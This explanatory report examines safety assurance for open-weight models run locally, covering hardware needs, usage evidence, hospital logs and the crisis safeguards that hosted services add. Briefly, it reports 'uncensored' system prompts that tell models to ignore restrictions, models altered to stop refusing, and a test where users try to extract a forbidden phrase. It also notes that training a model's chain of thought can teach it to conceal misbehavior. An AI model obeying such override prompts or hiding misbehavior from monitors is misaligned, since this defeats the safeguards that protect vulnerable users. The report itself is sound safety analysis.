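# Safety Assurance for Open-Weight AI Models Run Locally by Clinics and Individuals

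## Running an open-weight model on your own hardware

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under the licence set by its developer, the organization that trained it. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. Most people use language models by sending prompts through a website or app to a hosted provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and returns the reply. In local deployment, the model runs on hardware that the clinic or person controls, so prompts can stay on that hardware. Open-weight models can also be used through a hosted provider. For example, anyone can download Google's general-purpose model Gemma 4 26B or rent it, already running, through Google Cloud (*Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*).

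A hosted provider supplies computing power and also decides how to filter, monitor and repair the system. When a model runs on a local machine, those decisions fall to whoever set the machine up, and sometimes nobody makes them. This creates the problem of safety assurance, which is the evidence and continuing checks that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A hypothetical clinic has four doctors, one workstation and no IT department. The doctors want to run a model on the workstation to summarize referral letters, draft notes and look things up in patients' records. Another hypothetical user, who takes an antidepressant, runs a small model on a laptop. Late one evening they ask it whether a cold remedy is safe with their tablets, and mention in the same message that they have felt low for weeks. In principle, a doctor at the clinic reads the model's output before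 it affects a patient, whereas only the user reads the output on the laptop.

### The parts of a local system

The download is a file of weights. A separate program, the runtime, has to load the weights and generate text with them. Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM are common runtimes. The runtime first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text, then repeats the prediction with the longer text. A 300-word reply takes about 400 repetitions.

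The model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software has to convert a conversation into that form. In Google's sample code for Gemma 4, the program passes a list of messages, each with a role such as "user". The chat template is the markup that turns this list into a single text and marks where instructions, user messages and replies begin and end. The user's message usually comes after a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, such as to draft notes for a physician and never to suggest a dose that is missing from the record. A hosted provider writes the system prompt for its own app. On the workstation, the clinic has to write it, because the clinic is the deployer, meaning the organization or professional that puts an AI system to use. The person with the laptop has probably never heard of system prompts and gets whatever the app supplies, which may be nothing.

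All of this text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The catalog entry for NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* package lists a window of 256K tokens. Google has verified MedGemma 2, its medical version of Gemma 4, only up to 128K, according to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報). That is still about 95,000 English words, enough for most patients' letters and lab results.

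A local system may also be connected to records and tools. Suppose one of the four doctors asks about a patient's kidney function. MedGemma 2 can generate a query in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, or in SQL, the usual database language. A surrounding program runs the query against the clinic's record system and puts the lab values into the context window. The model may then generate a few lines of Python to calculate a kidney score, and another program has to run them, preferably in an isolated environment. After these steps, the model produces its answer. Because the model executes nothing itself, what it can reach depends on the permissions the clinic gave the surrounding program.

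Setting up a local model and agent takes very little skill. The instructions for AtomicChat's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it-GGUF* consist of five commands. They install llama.cpp, start it with a compressed Gemma 4 at an address that only the same computer can reach, install an agent program called OpenClaw, connect it to the model using an option named "accept-risk", and send the agent a first message.

A system that uses a local model can also have parts that run elsewhere. On its developer page for the *MedGemma* family, Google suggests using the local model to parse private health data and then sending anonymized requests to a larger hosted model. A claim that a system runs locally therefore needs to be checked for each part.

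### Why people run models locally

The first reason to run a model locally is confidentiality. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the legal argument for US practices under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA requires that identifiable patient information stay with the care organization or with a "business associate" bound by contract. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all offer such contracts on their enterprise tiers, so a clinic can use a hosted model lawfully. Nahm and colleagues object that the practice then depends on the vendor's data policies and prices, and must accept any changes to them. They see this as especially serious in dermatology, where the data include photographs of patients' bodies, some showing sexually transmitted infections. With a local model, no outside company needs to receive the photographs.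 Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality then depends on the practice's own access controls and logs, and that European rules on documentation and monitoring apply wherever the model runs.

Compliance is not an issue for a person running the model on their own laptop, but they may not want a company to hold a record of what they take and how they feel.

A second reason is that a local model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Hosted providers update and retire models, often within months, and a clinic that has tested a workflow on one version then has to test it again. Google Research's post introducing the first generation of *MedGemma* medical models says that developers get a snapshot with frozen parameters, which "unlike an API, will not change unexpectedly over time." (An API is the connection through which software uses a hosted model.) Anyone who tests a local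 model can therefore keep using the exact version they tested. But patients, drugs and guidelines change while the weights do not, and Nahm and colleagues warn that an isolated clinic may take longer to notice that its model's performance has declined.

A model on a phone or laptop works without an internet connection, so it can be used where connections are unreliable. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports Google's figures of 17 to 22 tokens per second for the small MedGemma 2 on three current phones, which is faster than most people read.

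Nahm and colleagues compare the cost of local and hosted models for a practice of four clinicians. They price a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory at about $3,500 and a suitable consumer graphics card at about $2,000. Hosted services with HIPAA contracts cost $30 to $60 per user per month, or $120 to $240 for four clinicians, so the Mac would pay for itself in about 15 to 29 months. This estimate counts only the purchase price. Someone also has to install and test the system, update the software and fix it when it fails, and in a clinic with no IT department that person is a doctor or a contractor. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal cost-effectiveness analysis, and they recommend that practices without IT support consider a hosted service. For an individual who already owns a suitable laptop, the model costs nothing extra, but a $3,500 machine bought to avoid one $30 monthly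 subscription would take almost ten years to pay for itself.

### Why memory limits the choice of model

To run at a usable speed, a model's weights should fit into fast memory, either on the graphics card or, on machines like the Mac, in memory that the processor and graphics unit share. The size follows from a multiplication. The larger MedGemma 2 has 25.2 billion parameters. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

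25.2 billion × 2 bytes = 50.4 GB

Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware, but this introduces some rounding error. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the same multiplication gives 12.6 GB.

Real files are larger. Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT QAT Q4_0* page lists 14.4 GB of weights for Google's official 4-bit file of Gemma 4 26B, the model underlying MedGemma 2. For MedGemma 2 itself, *「medgemma-2-26B-A4B-it-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, reports a measured average of 5.43 bits per parameter in the popular "4-bit" format Q4_K_M. The average exceeds 4 bits because the format keeps some layers at higher precision. The file is about 17.5 GB.

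The runtime also needs working memory, mainly for the text in the context window, and longer text needs more. Local Model Watch adds 20 percent to the file size to allow for this, which brings the 4-bit version to about 21 GB. That fits on a 24 GB consumer card but leaves little room for a long patient record. Google estimates that the 16-bit version needs roughly 58 GB and recommends a data-center card with at least 80 GB. The clinic's 64 GB Mac also has to hold its operating system, so in practice it would run a compressed copy. A laptop with 16 GB cannot hold even the 4-bit file.

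Some recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which regularly misleads buyers about how much memory they need. MedGemma 2 26B, for example, has 128 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, in each expert layer, and uses only eight of them for any one token. About 15 percent of its parameters (3.8 billion of 25.2 billion) are active per token, which makes the model much faster than its size would suggest. But the next token may need a different eight experts, so all 128 have to stay in memory. At 4 bits, the full model takes about 12.6 GB before any overhead, nearly seven times the 1.9 GB a buyer would expect from counting only the active parameters.

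Nahm and colleagues appear to make this mistake in their own hardware table. They give Mistral Large 3 a total of 675 billion parameters but list models of its class at 40 to 60 GB after 4-bit compression. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take about 338 GB. They also list DeepSeek V3.2, which has more than 600 billion parameters, at 20 to 30 GB and suggest a 48 GB graphics card for it, although its weights alone would take over 300 GB. These errors don't affect their cost argument, which rests on models of 14 to 33 billion parameters that do fit on the machines they price, but they make the table an unreliable guide for a clinic buying hardware.

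### MedGemma 2, and the distance to hosted models

Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026. In *Introducing MedGemma 2*, Mohta and Golden (2026) offer it to developers of clinical tools for "servers or offline devices", and it comes in a size for each. The 26B version is for hospital servers, private clouds and other local hosting. The E4B version is for phones, tablets and laptops, including offline clinic workstations. E4B stands for an "effective" 4 billion parameters, but like the active-parameter count, this figure understates how much memory the model needs. Hugging Face lists the general-purpose Gemma 4 E4B at 8.0 billion parameters, which explains why the medical version needs about 18 GB at 16 bits. A compressed build needs 4 or 5 GB.

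The scores below are Google's own, as 自由時報 reports them, with the corresponding general-purpose Gemma 4 in brackets.

| | MedGemma 2 26B | MedGemma 2 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16 bits | about 58 GB | about 18 GB |
| MedAgentBench: multi-step tasks with patient records | 86.3% (81.3%) | 53.3% (48.7%) |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified: clinical formulas | 72.8% (66.2%) | 59.1% (37.9%) |
| Answering from supplied literature and guidelines (Google's internal test) | over 94% | over 94% |

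The medical training helps both model sizes, but the difference between the sizes is larger than most of the gains from that training, and which size a user can run depends on the device's memory. The model that fits on a phone fails almost half the tasks that involve multi-step work in patient records. Both sizes score above 94 percent when answering questions about a document if they are given the right one.

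Nahm and colleagues say that hosted frontier models still lead on the most demanding diagnostic reasoning, but they give no figure for the gap and say that comparative data do not exist for most dermatology tasks. They also say that leading open-weight models now come close to proprietary ones on many reasoning tests, but the large open-weight models they describe have hundreds of billions of parameters and do not fit on the clinic's workstation. The clinic is limited to a small open model, and the model's size may well put it further behind hosted models than its being open does. On narrow tasks, a small model can do as well as a larger one. Nahm and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters removed names and other identifiers from medical documents about equally well, with accuracy above 98 percent. The four doctors can reasonably expect good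 summaries from their workstation, but they should expect clearly less help with a difficult differential diagnosis than a hosted frontier model would give them.

### Safety assurance, privacy and accuracy

Evidence that a local model keeps conversations private does not show that it is safe for the people who rely on it, or vice versa. People who recommend local models tend to call them safe when they mean private. The laptop user's question about the cold remedy may never leave the machine, but the answer may still be dangerous.

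Benchmark accuracy is more relevant but still insufficient. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small MedGemma 2 correctly answers 82.3 percent of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, compared with 69.1 percent for its predecessor. Each exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and has one correct option, but the message on the laptop names neither the antidepressant nor the cold remedy. A good reply would ask about both. It would also address the low mood, which the person mentioned but did not ask about. Percentage accuracy also treats all errors alike, though wrong answers about a rare syndrome and a maximum dose do very different harm.

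The definition includes the words "for a stated use", and "helping with patients" is too vague a use for the clinic to test. For "drafting notes that a doctor corrects before filing", the clinic could gather evidence on how often the drafts contain errors, how serious the errors are, and how many the doctors catch at the end of a long day. The definition also refers to a "system", so the evidence has to cover the compressed weights, the runtime, the template, the system prompt and the connections to the records, as configured on that workstation.

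Published scores seldom cover that combination. Faisal notes that Google has released no accuracy figures for the compressed offline build of the small model, the build most likely to be used on a phone. Licence terms may also hinder independent testing. Gemma 4 is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but MedGemma 2 is covered by Google's own health AI terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses. Local Model Watch, which carries advertising, did not run MedGemma 2 because it could not establish that it met the conditions for commercial use.

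## What is known about who runs local models and for what

Testing a local model for a stated use requires knowing what people use it for. A hosted provider can learn this from the messages that pass through its servers. A local model may leave no record outside the machine it runs on, so researchers have to rely on other evidence: downloads of the weights, machines that accept requests from anyone on the internet, traffic through companies that host open models, and logs that a few institutions publish. This evidence shows fairly well which models people run, and one hospital's logs show what its staff asked. It does not provide even a rough estimate of how many private individuals ask local models about drugs or distress.

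### Download counts

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, displays a download count for each model. According to its *Models Download Stats*, this is the number of requests for particular files in the model's folder, by default config.json, a short list of settings. HEAD requests, in which a program asks for a file's details without fetching it, also count, so a program that only checks whether its copy is current can add a download each time it starts. The count includes repeat requests by the same user, although Hugging Face offers counts of unique downloaders to publishers who pay for an add-on.

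Automated software accounts for much of the traffic on Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the runtime vLLM downloads an old model called OPT-125M during its developers' automated tests. Hugging Face has also counted tens of millions of requests from coding agents. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, a model named all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, or almost once for every five people on Earth. That model turns text into numbers for search engines and cannot hold a conversation.

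Hugging Face's download count also misses users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that an organization may copy a model to its own servers once and never download it again, so a large deployment can count as a single download. Ollama normally fetches models from its own library, so most of its users don't appear in Hugging Face's figures.

OpenMed, a project that publishes small medical models, shows that a large download count may mean little. A disputed figure puts its downloads at 340 million. *OpenMed 2025 Year in Review*, posted by the project's founder, MaziyarPanahi, in early January 2026, half a year after launch, gives a total of 29.7 million for 481 models. It also lists 551,800 downloads of the project's software package and 707 followers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites Hugging Face's figures for 2026 up to mid-August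 of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, so a total of 340 million would put OpenMed between the two.

The larger figure could conceivably be a count of requests. For the count to rise from 29.7 million to that figure in the eleven months to December 2026, OpenMed's 2,269 models would have to average at least 12,400 requests a month each. OpenMed's page lists one model with 156,000 downloads, but eight of the ten most recently updated models have fewer than 100.

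Neither total can be converted into a number of users, and even an accurate user count would be of little help in estimating how many people use the models for medical advice. Most of OpenMed's models label drug and disease names in a text or find identifiers so that they can be removed. A hospital program that downloads such a model again for every batch of letters could generate thousands of downloads without anyone asking the model a question.

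Careful counting makes download figures somewhat more informative. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its internal logs. They counted each user at most once a day and, for their main rankings, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent. It repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them. Another account, mlx-community, does the same for Apple computers and had 2.6 percent.

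These shares are the best sign in the download data that many people run models on their own machines. But they are shares of downloads, so someone who tries ten models in a weekend counts ten times as much as someone who installs one and uses it every night.

Download figures are more trustworthy for comparing models with each other. *The ATOM Report* tracks about 1,500 text-generating models and finds that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Models of this size fit on ordinary computers once compressed. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, repeated its analysis without the most-downloaded 1 percent of models and got nearly the same results, so a few very large download counts do not explain its findings. This check can't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by scripts.

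### Internet scans

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to scan for computers on which Ollama answers requests from anyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 7.23 million observations over 293 days of scanning. The scans found 175,108 distinct hosts (machines reachable over the internet) in 130 countries.

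Most of these hosts appeared only intermittently. SentinelLABS observed 36 percent of them exactly once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, were observed more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations.

The hosts varied much less in the models they ran than in where they were located. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days. Of the quantizations observed, 72 percent were 4-bit and 19 percent were 16-bit. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M appeared on 48 percent of hosts. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 percent of hosts. At 4 bits, the weights of these models take roughly 4 to 7 GB. The scan ended before Gemma 4 and MedGemma 2 came out, so the ranking of families has probably changed. The preference for 4-bit files has probably persisted, because it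 follows from the price of memory. This preference matters for assurance because developers usually test their models at higher precision than most of these owners use.

The scan shows very little about what people use local models for. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1 percent of the total, with a standard "uncensored" system prompt, which instructs the model to ignore its restrictions. This is certainly an undercount, because SentinelLABS could read only the prompts that Ollama returns on request. An owner can also download a model that someone has already altered to stop it refusing, which needs no special prompt.

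SentinelLABS also reports that 48 percent of hosts advertise tool calling, the ability to request actions from other software. Ollama lists tool calling as a property of the model, so the figure does not show how many owners have connected tools, although SentinelLABS treats it as a sign that owners have set up their systems to take actions.

For *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys had earlier tried questioning the models directly. It found 21,100 hosts in a snapshot of a single day in September 2025. More than half were in one Amazon network, where most machines ran 49 or more separate services. Running that many services suggests a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers put online to attract attackers, rather than an ordinary user's computer. After excluding hosts with more than 45 services, Censys had about 10,600 left. It sent each of them two questions, one about the model's purpose and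 one about its prompt, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

Many replies were stock self-descriptions, but numerous others described a purpose related to psychology or "mental health". These are the closest either scan comes to evidence of local models in sensitive roles. Censys does not give a count of these replies, and a model's description of itself is weak evidence. For example, one machine returned a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT running on GPT-4, a model that nobody could download.

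SentinelLABS describes no filter for honeypots, so its total of 175,108 may include an unknown number of them. The total may also count a home computer several times if its internet address changed during the 293 days. The Censys figure of about 10,600 is the better estimate of how many real machines are exposed at any one moment.

Some of these machines are rented in the cloud, so they are not local in the sense of hardware that the user controls. SentinelLABS places 32 percent of its hosts with the largest cloud companies. Another 32 percent are on telecom and residential networks, and 16 to 19 percent could not be attributed, depending on the method of classification. The scan cannot distinguish a student's gaming PC from a computer in a family doctor's practice on a consumer network, so it cannot be used to identify or count clinics.

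The search would not have found the two hypothetical users from the previous section, because Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. A machine becomes visible only after somebody changes that setting. The search also did not cover people who run LM Studio or llama.cpp. The 175,108 hosts are therefore a subset of local installations, weighted towards careless owners and people who wanted remote access, and nobody knows what fraction of all local installations they represent.

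### A hospital's logs

Logs give a much clearer picture of the people they cover. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, on the hospital's own server. When staff open it inside the record system, software around the model fetches the patient's allergies, medication and chronic conditions, along with up to 20 clinical documents, and adds them to the prompt.

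Twenty-eight senior physicians from nine specialties tried the assistant for a month. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped using it after an initial try. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it.

| Purpose of the first message | Pilot (482 conversations) | Whole hospital (14,910 conversations) |
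|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarizing | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Differential diagnosis (pilot) or clinical decision support (whole hospital) | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Most of this is clerical work, much like what the four doctors want from their workstation. The diagnostic share falls sharply between the two columns, but this may be partly because they use different labels and the later one includes nurses and students, who may have less occasion to ask for a diagnosis. Even so, people at one hospital asked for help with a clinical decision in 1,643 conversations (11 percent), or about ten a day.

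The percentages also depend on the hospital's method. To protect patients, Griot and colleagues had Qwen3-235B itself sort the pilot conversations rather than read them themselves. The model used only the first message and an automatically generated title, so a conversation that began with a request for a summary and ended with a question about a dose would count as summarizing. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that conversations did change purpose.

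Use was broad but light. The 1,028 people averaged between 14 and 15 conversations each in just over five months, and 561 of them came back at least once a week. The paper gives these weekly users' median activity as one conversation per day, but this can only refer to days on which they opened the assistant. If all 561 had held one conversation every day, they would have produced about 89,000 in that period, six times the actual total.

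Staff could rate each reply. In the pilot they rated 47 of 815, or 5.8 percent, and 22 of those ratings were negative. Omissions were the most common stated complaint. In one case the assistant lacked pathology results because of an indexing fault in the hospital's own data, which a better model could not fix. One doctor noticed that the assistant had misread parts of a score for bleeding risk. Once the whole hospital had access, people left only 190 ratings, on less than 1 percent of replies, and 100 of those were negative.

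Griot and colleagues attribute the drop to the pilot's volunteers, who were enthusiasts and knew they were being observed. They conclude that voluntary ratings are not enough to supervise such a system, and suggest sampling conversations at random or having a second model screen the replies. The 100 complaints don't give an error rate, because more than 99 percent of the replies have no rating and a doctor who misses an error won't report it.

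It is unclear how far these findings apply to small practices. The hospital's server cost $400,000, though other projects share it, and a data protection officer and a legal department took part in the launch. Griot and colleagues think smaller models on hardware costing less than $50,000 would be adequate for many retrieval and summarizing tasks. Even so, $50,000 is more than ten times the price of the clinic's workstation. Doctors in small practices also have less extensive records to search, so a larger share of their questions may be about general medicine. The Brussels logs also contain no questions from patients themselves.

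### Open models on other companies' servers

Some statistics on "open model use" describe hosted services. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to many models running on company servers. It can measure how much text each model handles, which reflects actual use better than download counts do. Lambert and Brand analyzed its data on the ten most-used open models of each month. The share of Chinese models rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. The share of Meta, which makes Llama, fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later.

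In the SentinelLABS scan, which covers much of the same period, Llama was the most common family. The two results can both be correct, partly because a zero on OpenRouter means only that no Llama model made the monthly top ten. The users also differ. OpenRouter customers pay by the amount of text and can choose models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as DeepSeek's, while laptop owners are limited to models that fit into memory and may keep an old one for a year because it still works. Using OpenRouter's figures to decide which models need testing for home use would therefore lead to testing the wrong ones.

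OpenRouter traffic may not represent even hosted use well. Longpre and colleagues considered using it for their study but decided against it because OpenRouter's users and selection of models are limited, and it attracts traffic for models that customers can't easily rent elsewhere.

Headlines rarely separate hosted from local use, although only local use keeps users' messages from reaching a company. Rai reports that Alibaba's models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, and that Alibaba also distributes the same models through its own cloud. A download counts once whether it comes from a company about to serve a million customers or from one person with a laptop.

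A hosted provider that holds all its users' conversations can draw a random sample, have a model sort it by topic, and publish the proportion that concerns medication or suicidal thoughts. It can repeat this after each update. The hospital in Brussels did something similar because it is, in effect, the hosted provider for its own staff. Nobody can draw such a sample from a hundred thousand separate laptops running local models.

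The proportion of sensitive questions on a hosted service may not hold for local models, because the people who choose local models are not a random selection of users. Someone with an embarrassing symptom has a good reason to avoid a company's server, which would make sensitive questions more common on local machines. But people who install a runtime for fun may mostly write code with it, which would make such questions rarer. The download counts and scans don't show which effect is larger.

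### Sensitive questions and how to count them

Some people very probably do ask local models for sensitive advice. The programs are easy to install, models small enough for a laptop dominate the downloads, and some exposed machines are labelled as mental health assistants. Direct evidence on clinicians comes from one hospital, where a minority of conversations concerned decisions about patients. This evidence isn't enough to estimate how many people use local models, what share of their questions are sensitive, or how much harm bad answers have done. It therefore gives no more support to a safety argument that assumes hardly anyone seeks such advice than to one that assumes millions do.

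The easiest improvement without new data would be for developers who buy Hugging Face's counts of unique downloaders to publish them for their medical models. These counts are closer to the number of people or organizations than counts of requests are, but they do not show whether anybody used the model.

Surveys can ask about use directly, provided they ask where the model runs. A doctor who reports "using AI" may mean ChatGPT, a dictation service or a model on the practice's own workstation, and the person who answers for a practice may not know what a colleague has on a laptop. Surveys of the public need large samples if few people run local models. If 1 percent of adults ran one, a survey of 2,000 adults would find about 20 of them. If half of those 20 said they had asked the model about their health, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would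 take about 38,000 survey respondents.

People may also be unwilling to admit that they asked a computer about an overdose. A technique called randomized response gives them cover. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads and tells the truth on tails. If *p* is the true share of people who have asked such a question, then

share of "yes" answers = 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*

so 55 percent "yes" implies that *p* is 10 percent. A "yes" from any one person may mean only that the coin came up heads. The cost is precision: with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error grows from about 2 points to about 6.

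With opt-in telemetry, the runtime would send usage data to its maker if the user consented. It could report only which model ran and for how long, which would establish how many people actively use local models without collecting what they wrote. To learn about topics, the program would have to sort conversations on the device and send only a category, and it could apply the same coin toss before sending. But many people run a local model so that nothing leaves the machine. Those with the most to hide would be the most likely to decline, so the results would probably understate sensitive use.

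Donated logs would be the most informative, because researchers could read both the question and the answer, but they are also the most intrusive. A person who writes about a marriage or a sick parent reveals someone else's private life as well as their own, and donors are likely to withhold the conversations that matter most. For a clinic, sharing logs that contain patient data would defeat the main purpose of running the model locally. The clinic could first remove names with a de-identification model like OpenMed's, also running locally, but a rare disease and a date may still be enough to identify a patient.

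A clinic could instead copy the Brussels method, sorting its conversations on its own machine and releasing only the totals. Someone would still have to check a sample by hand to see whether a small model sorts them correctly. Totals can also expose the staff. In a practice with four doctors, a weekly table showing one conversation about addiction treatment may let a colleague guess who had it and about which patient. In Bonn, a works council barred the monitoring of employees through usage statistics.

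## The safeguards that a hosted service supplies and a local copy lacks

A hosted provider that can read its users' conversations can also act on them. Suppose someone types that they have taken too many paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets. They need to contact emergency services or a poison center at once, even if they feel well, because liver damage may cause few symptoms on the first day and the antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose. The message does not show whether the overdose was deliberate or an accident, such as taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol on top of paracetamol tablets for toothache.

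The table compares how this message is handled by a consumer chat app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and by a laptop running gpt-oss-20b with no system prompt and nothing else added. gpt-oss-20b is the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, and it runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

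| What can act on the message | Hosted chat app | Bare local model | Travels with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The provider writes and updates them | None | No |
| Input classifier | Scans for signs of risk | None | No |
| Safety training | Shapes the reply | Shapes the reply | Yes |
| Output filter | Can hide or block text | None | No |
| Crisis contacts | Banner with local helplines | Only what the model learned in training | Only in that form |
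| Account monitoring | Can link conversations and alert people | None | No |
| Incident review | The provider's staff | The owner, if anyone | No |
| Later correction | Reaches every user | The owner has to install it | No |

### From the message to the reply

Anthropic publishes one version of the instructions that its chat app places before a conversation. This document, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), contains two rules that nearly cover the paracetamol message. When someone mentions distress and asks for information, including about medications, that they could use to harm themselves, Claude should withhold it and address the distress. When someone asks about illegal drugs, Claude should explain overdose signs and when to get help. Neither rule quite fits, because paracetamol is legal and the person is reporting an overdose, not asking about one. The reply therefore depends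 heavily on the model's training.

The instructions also keep the model's information current. Anthropic uses a line of text in them to direct people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has closed. The training data of gpt-oss-20b ends in June 2024, so without such a line the model may give out the number of a service that closed later.

Because Anthropic's text is public, the laptop's owner could paste it into the local model's system prompt, but it would probably work less well there. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to obtain the phrase anyway. gpt-oss-20b passed 64 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of the same period. The test is an imperfect guide, because someone who has taken an overdose isn't trying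 to trick the model, but it suggests that the small model follows written rules less reliably. The public text is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, other chats, including those with web search, use versions that the company does not publish.

Anthropic says that a small AI model, separate from the one that replies to users, scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm. When this classifier detects risk, the app displays a banner with helpline contacts, regardless of the quality of the chatbot's reply. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, so a user in Britain sees the Samaritans and a user in the United States sees the 988 line.

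A helpline alone is not enough for the paracetamol message, however. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* directs medical emergencies to emergency services instead. If the person says they took the tablets for toothache, a classifier built to detect suicidal thoughts may not flag the message.

Crisis banners also fail to appear when they should. Moen's review on a wellness app's website, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026), reports a test in which a hosted health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 58 percent. Claude did better in tests by Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. It offered crisis contacts when testers signaled self-harm, and kept offering them when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

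Safety training is the only safeguard in the table that the laptop's copy keeps in full, and OpenAI's open models don't appear to have received less of it than its hosted ones. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about intent to self-harm, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe output 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for o4-mini and 84.9 percent for GPT-4o, then a widely used hosted model. But language models graded the replies by checking whether they broke OpenAI's content policy. A sympathetic reply that advised the person to rest and see how they felt in the morning might well pass, even though following that advice could destroy their liver.

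Even a well-trained model still needs safeguards outside its weights. In testing, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, which is separate from the weights. Anyone running the same weights without that prompt would still have had the problem. Nobody can download Claude, but businesses can pay to use it through the API, where updates to the claude.ai prompt do not apply.

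A provider can also hide or block text before the user reads it. Models like gpt-oss-20b write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss models to keep this reasoning presentable, because such training can teach a model to conceal misbehavior. It warns that the reasoning may contain invented or unsuitable content and that developers should filter or summarize it before showing it to users. A local program that shows the unfiltered reasoning could display a discarded guess about a safe dose above the actual answer.

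### After the reply

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets users name one adult as a trusted contact, who has to accept the role in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets an email, text message or app notification.

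Help that comes within an hour can still make a difference after a paracetamol overdose. But to protect the user's privacy, the notification says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in. A friend who doesn't know about the tablets may wait until after work to call. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of its crisis safeguards describes anyone at the company calling an ambulance. The feature also helps only people who set it up beforehand, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in crisis may find it difficult to set up.

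Monitoring can also connect separate conversations. A person might write on Monday that life is not worth living and ask on Thursday, in a new chat, how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. Thursday's question looks ordinary by itself. For such cases, OpenAI has a separate model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in suicide and self-harm cases, recent updates improved safe responses by 39 percent across conversations and by 50 percent within long single conversations. If these are relative gains, 50 percent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent, leaving 40 percent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90, leaving 10 percent unsafe. On the laptop, Thursday's chat starts blank unless the owner has installed a memory feature.

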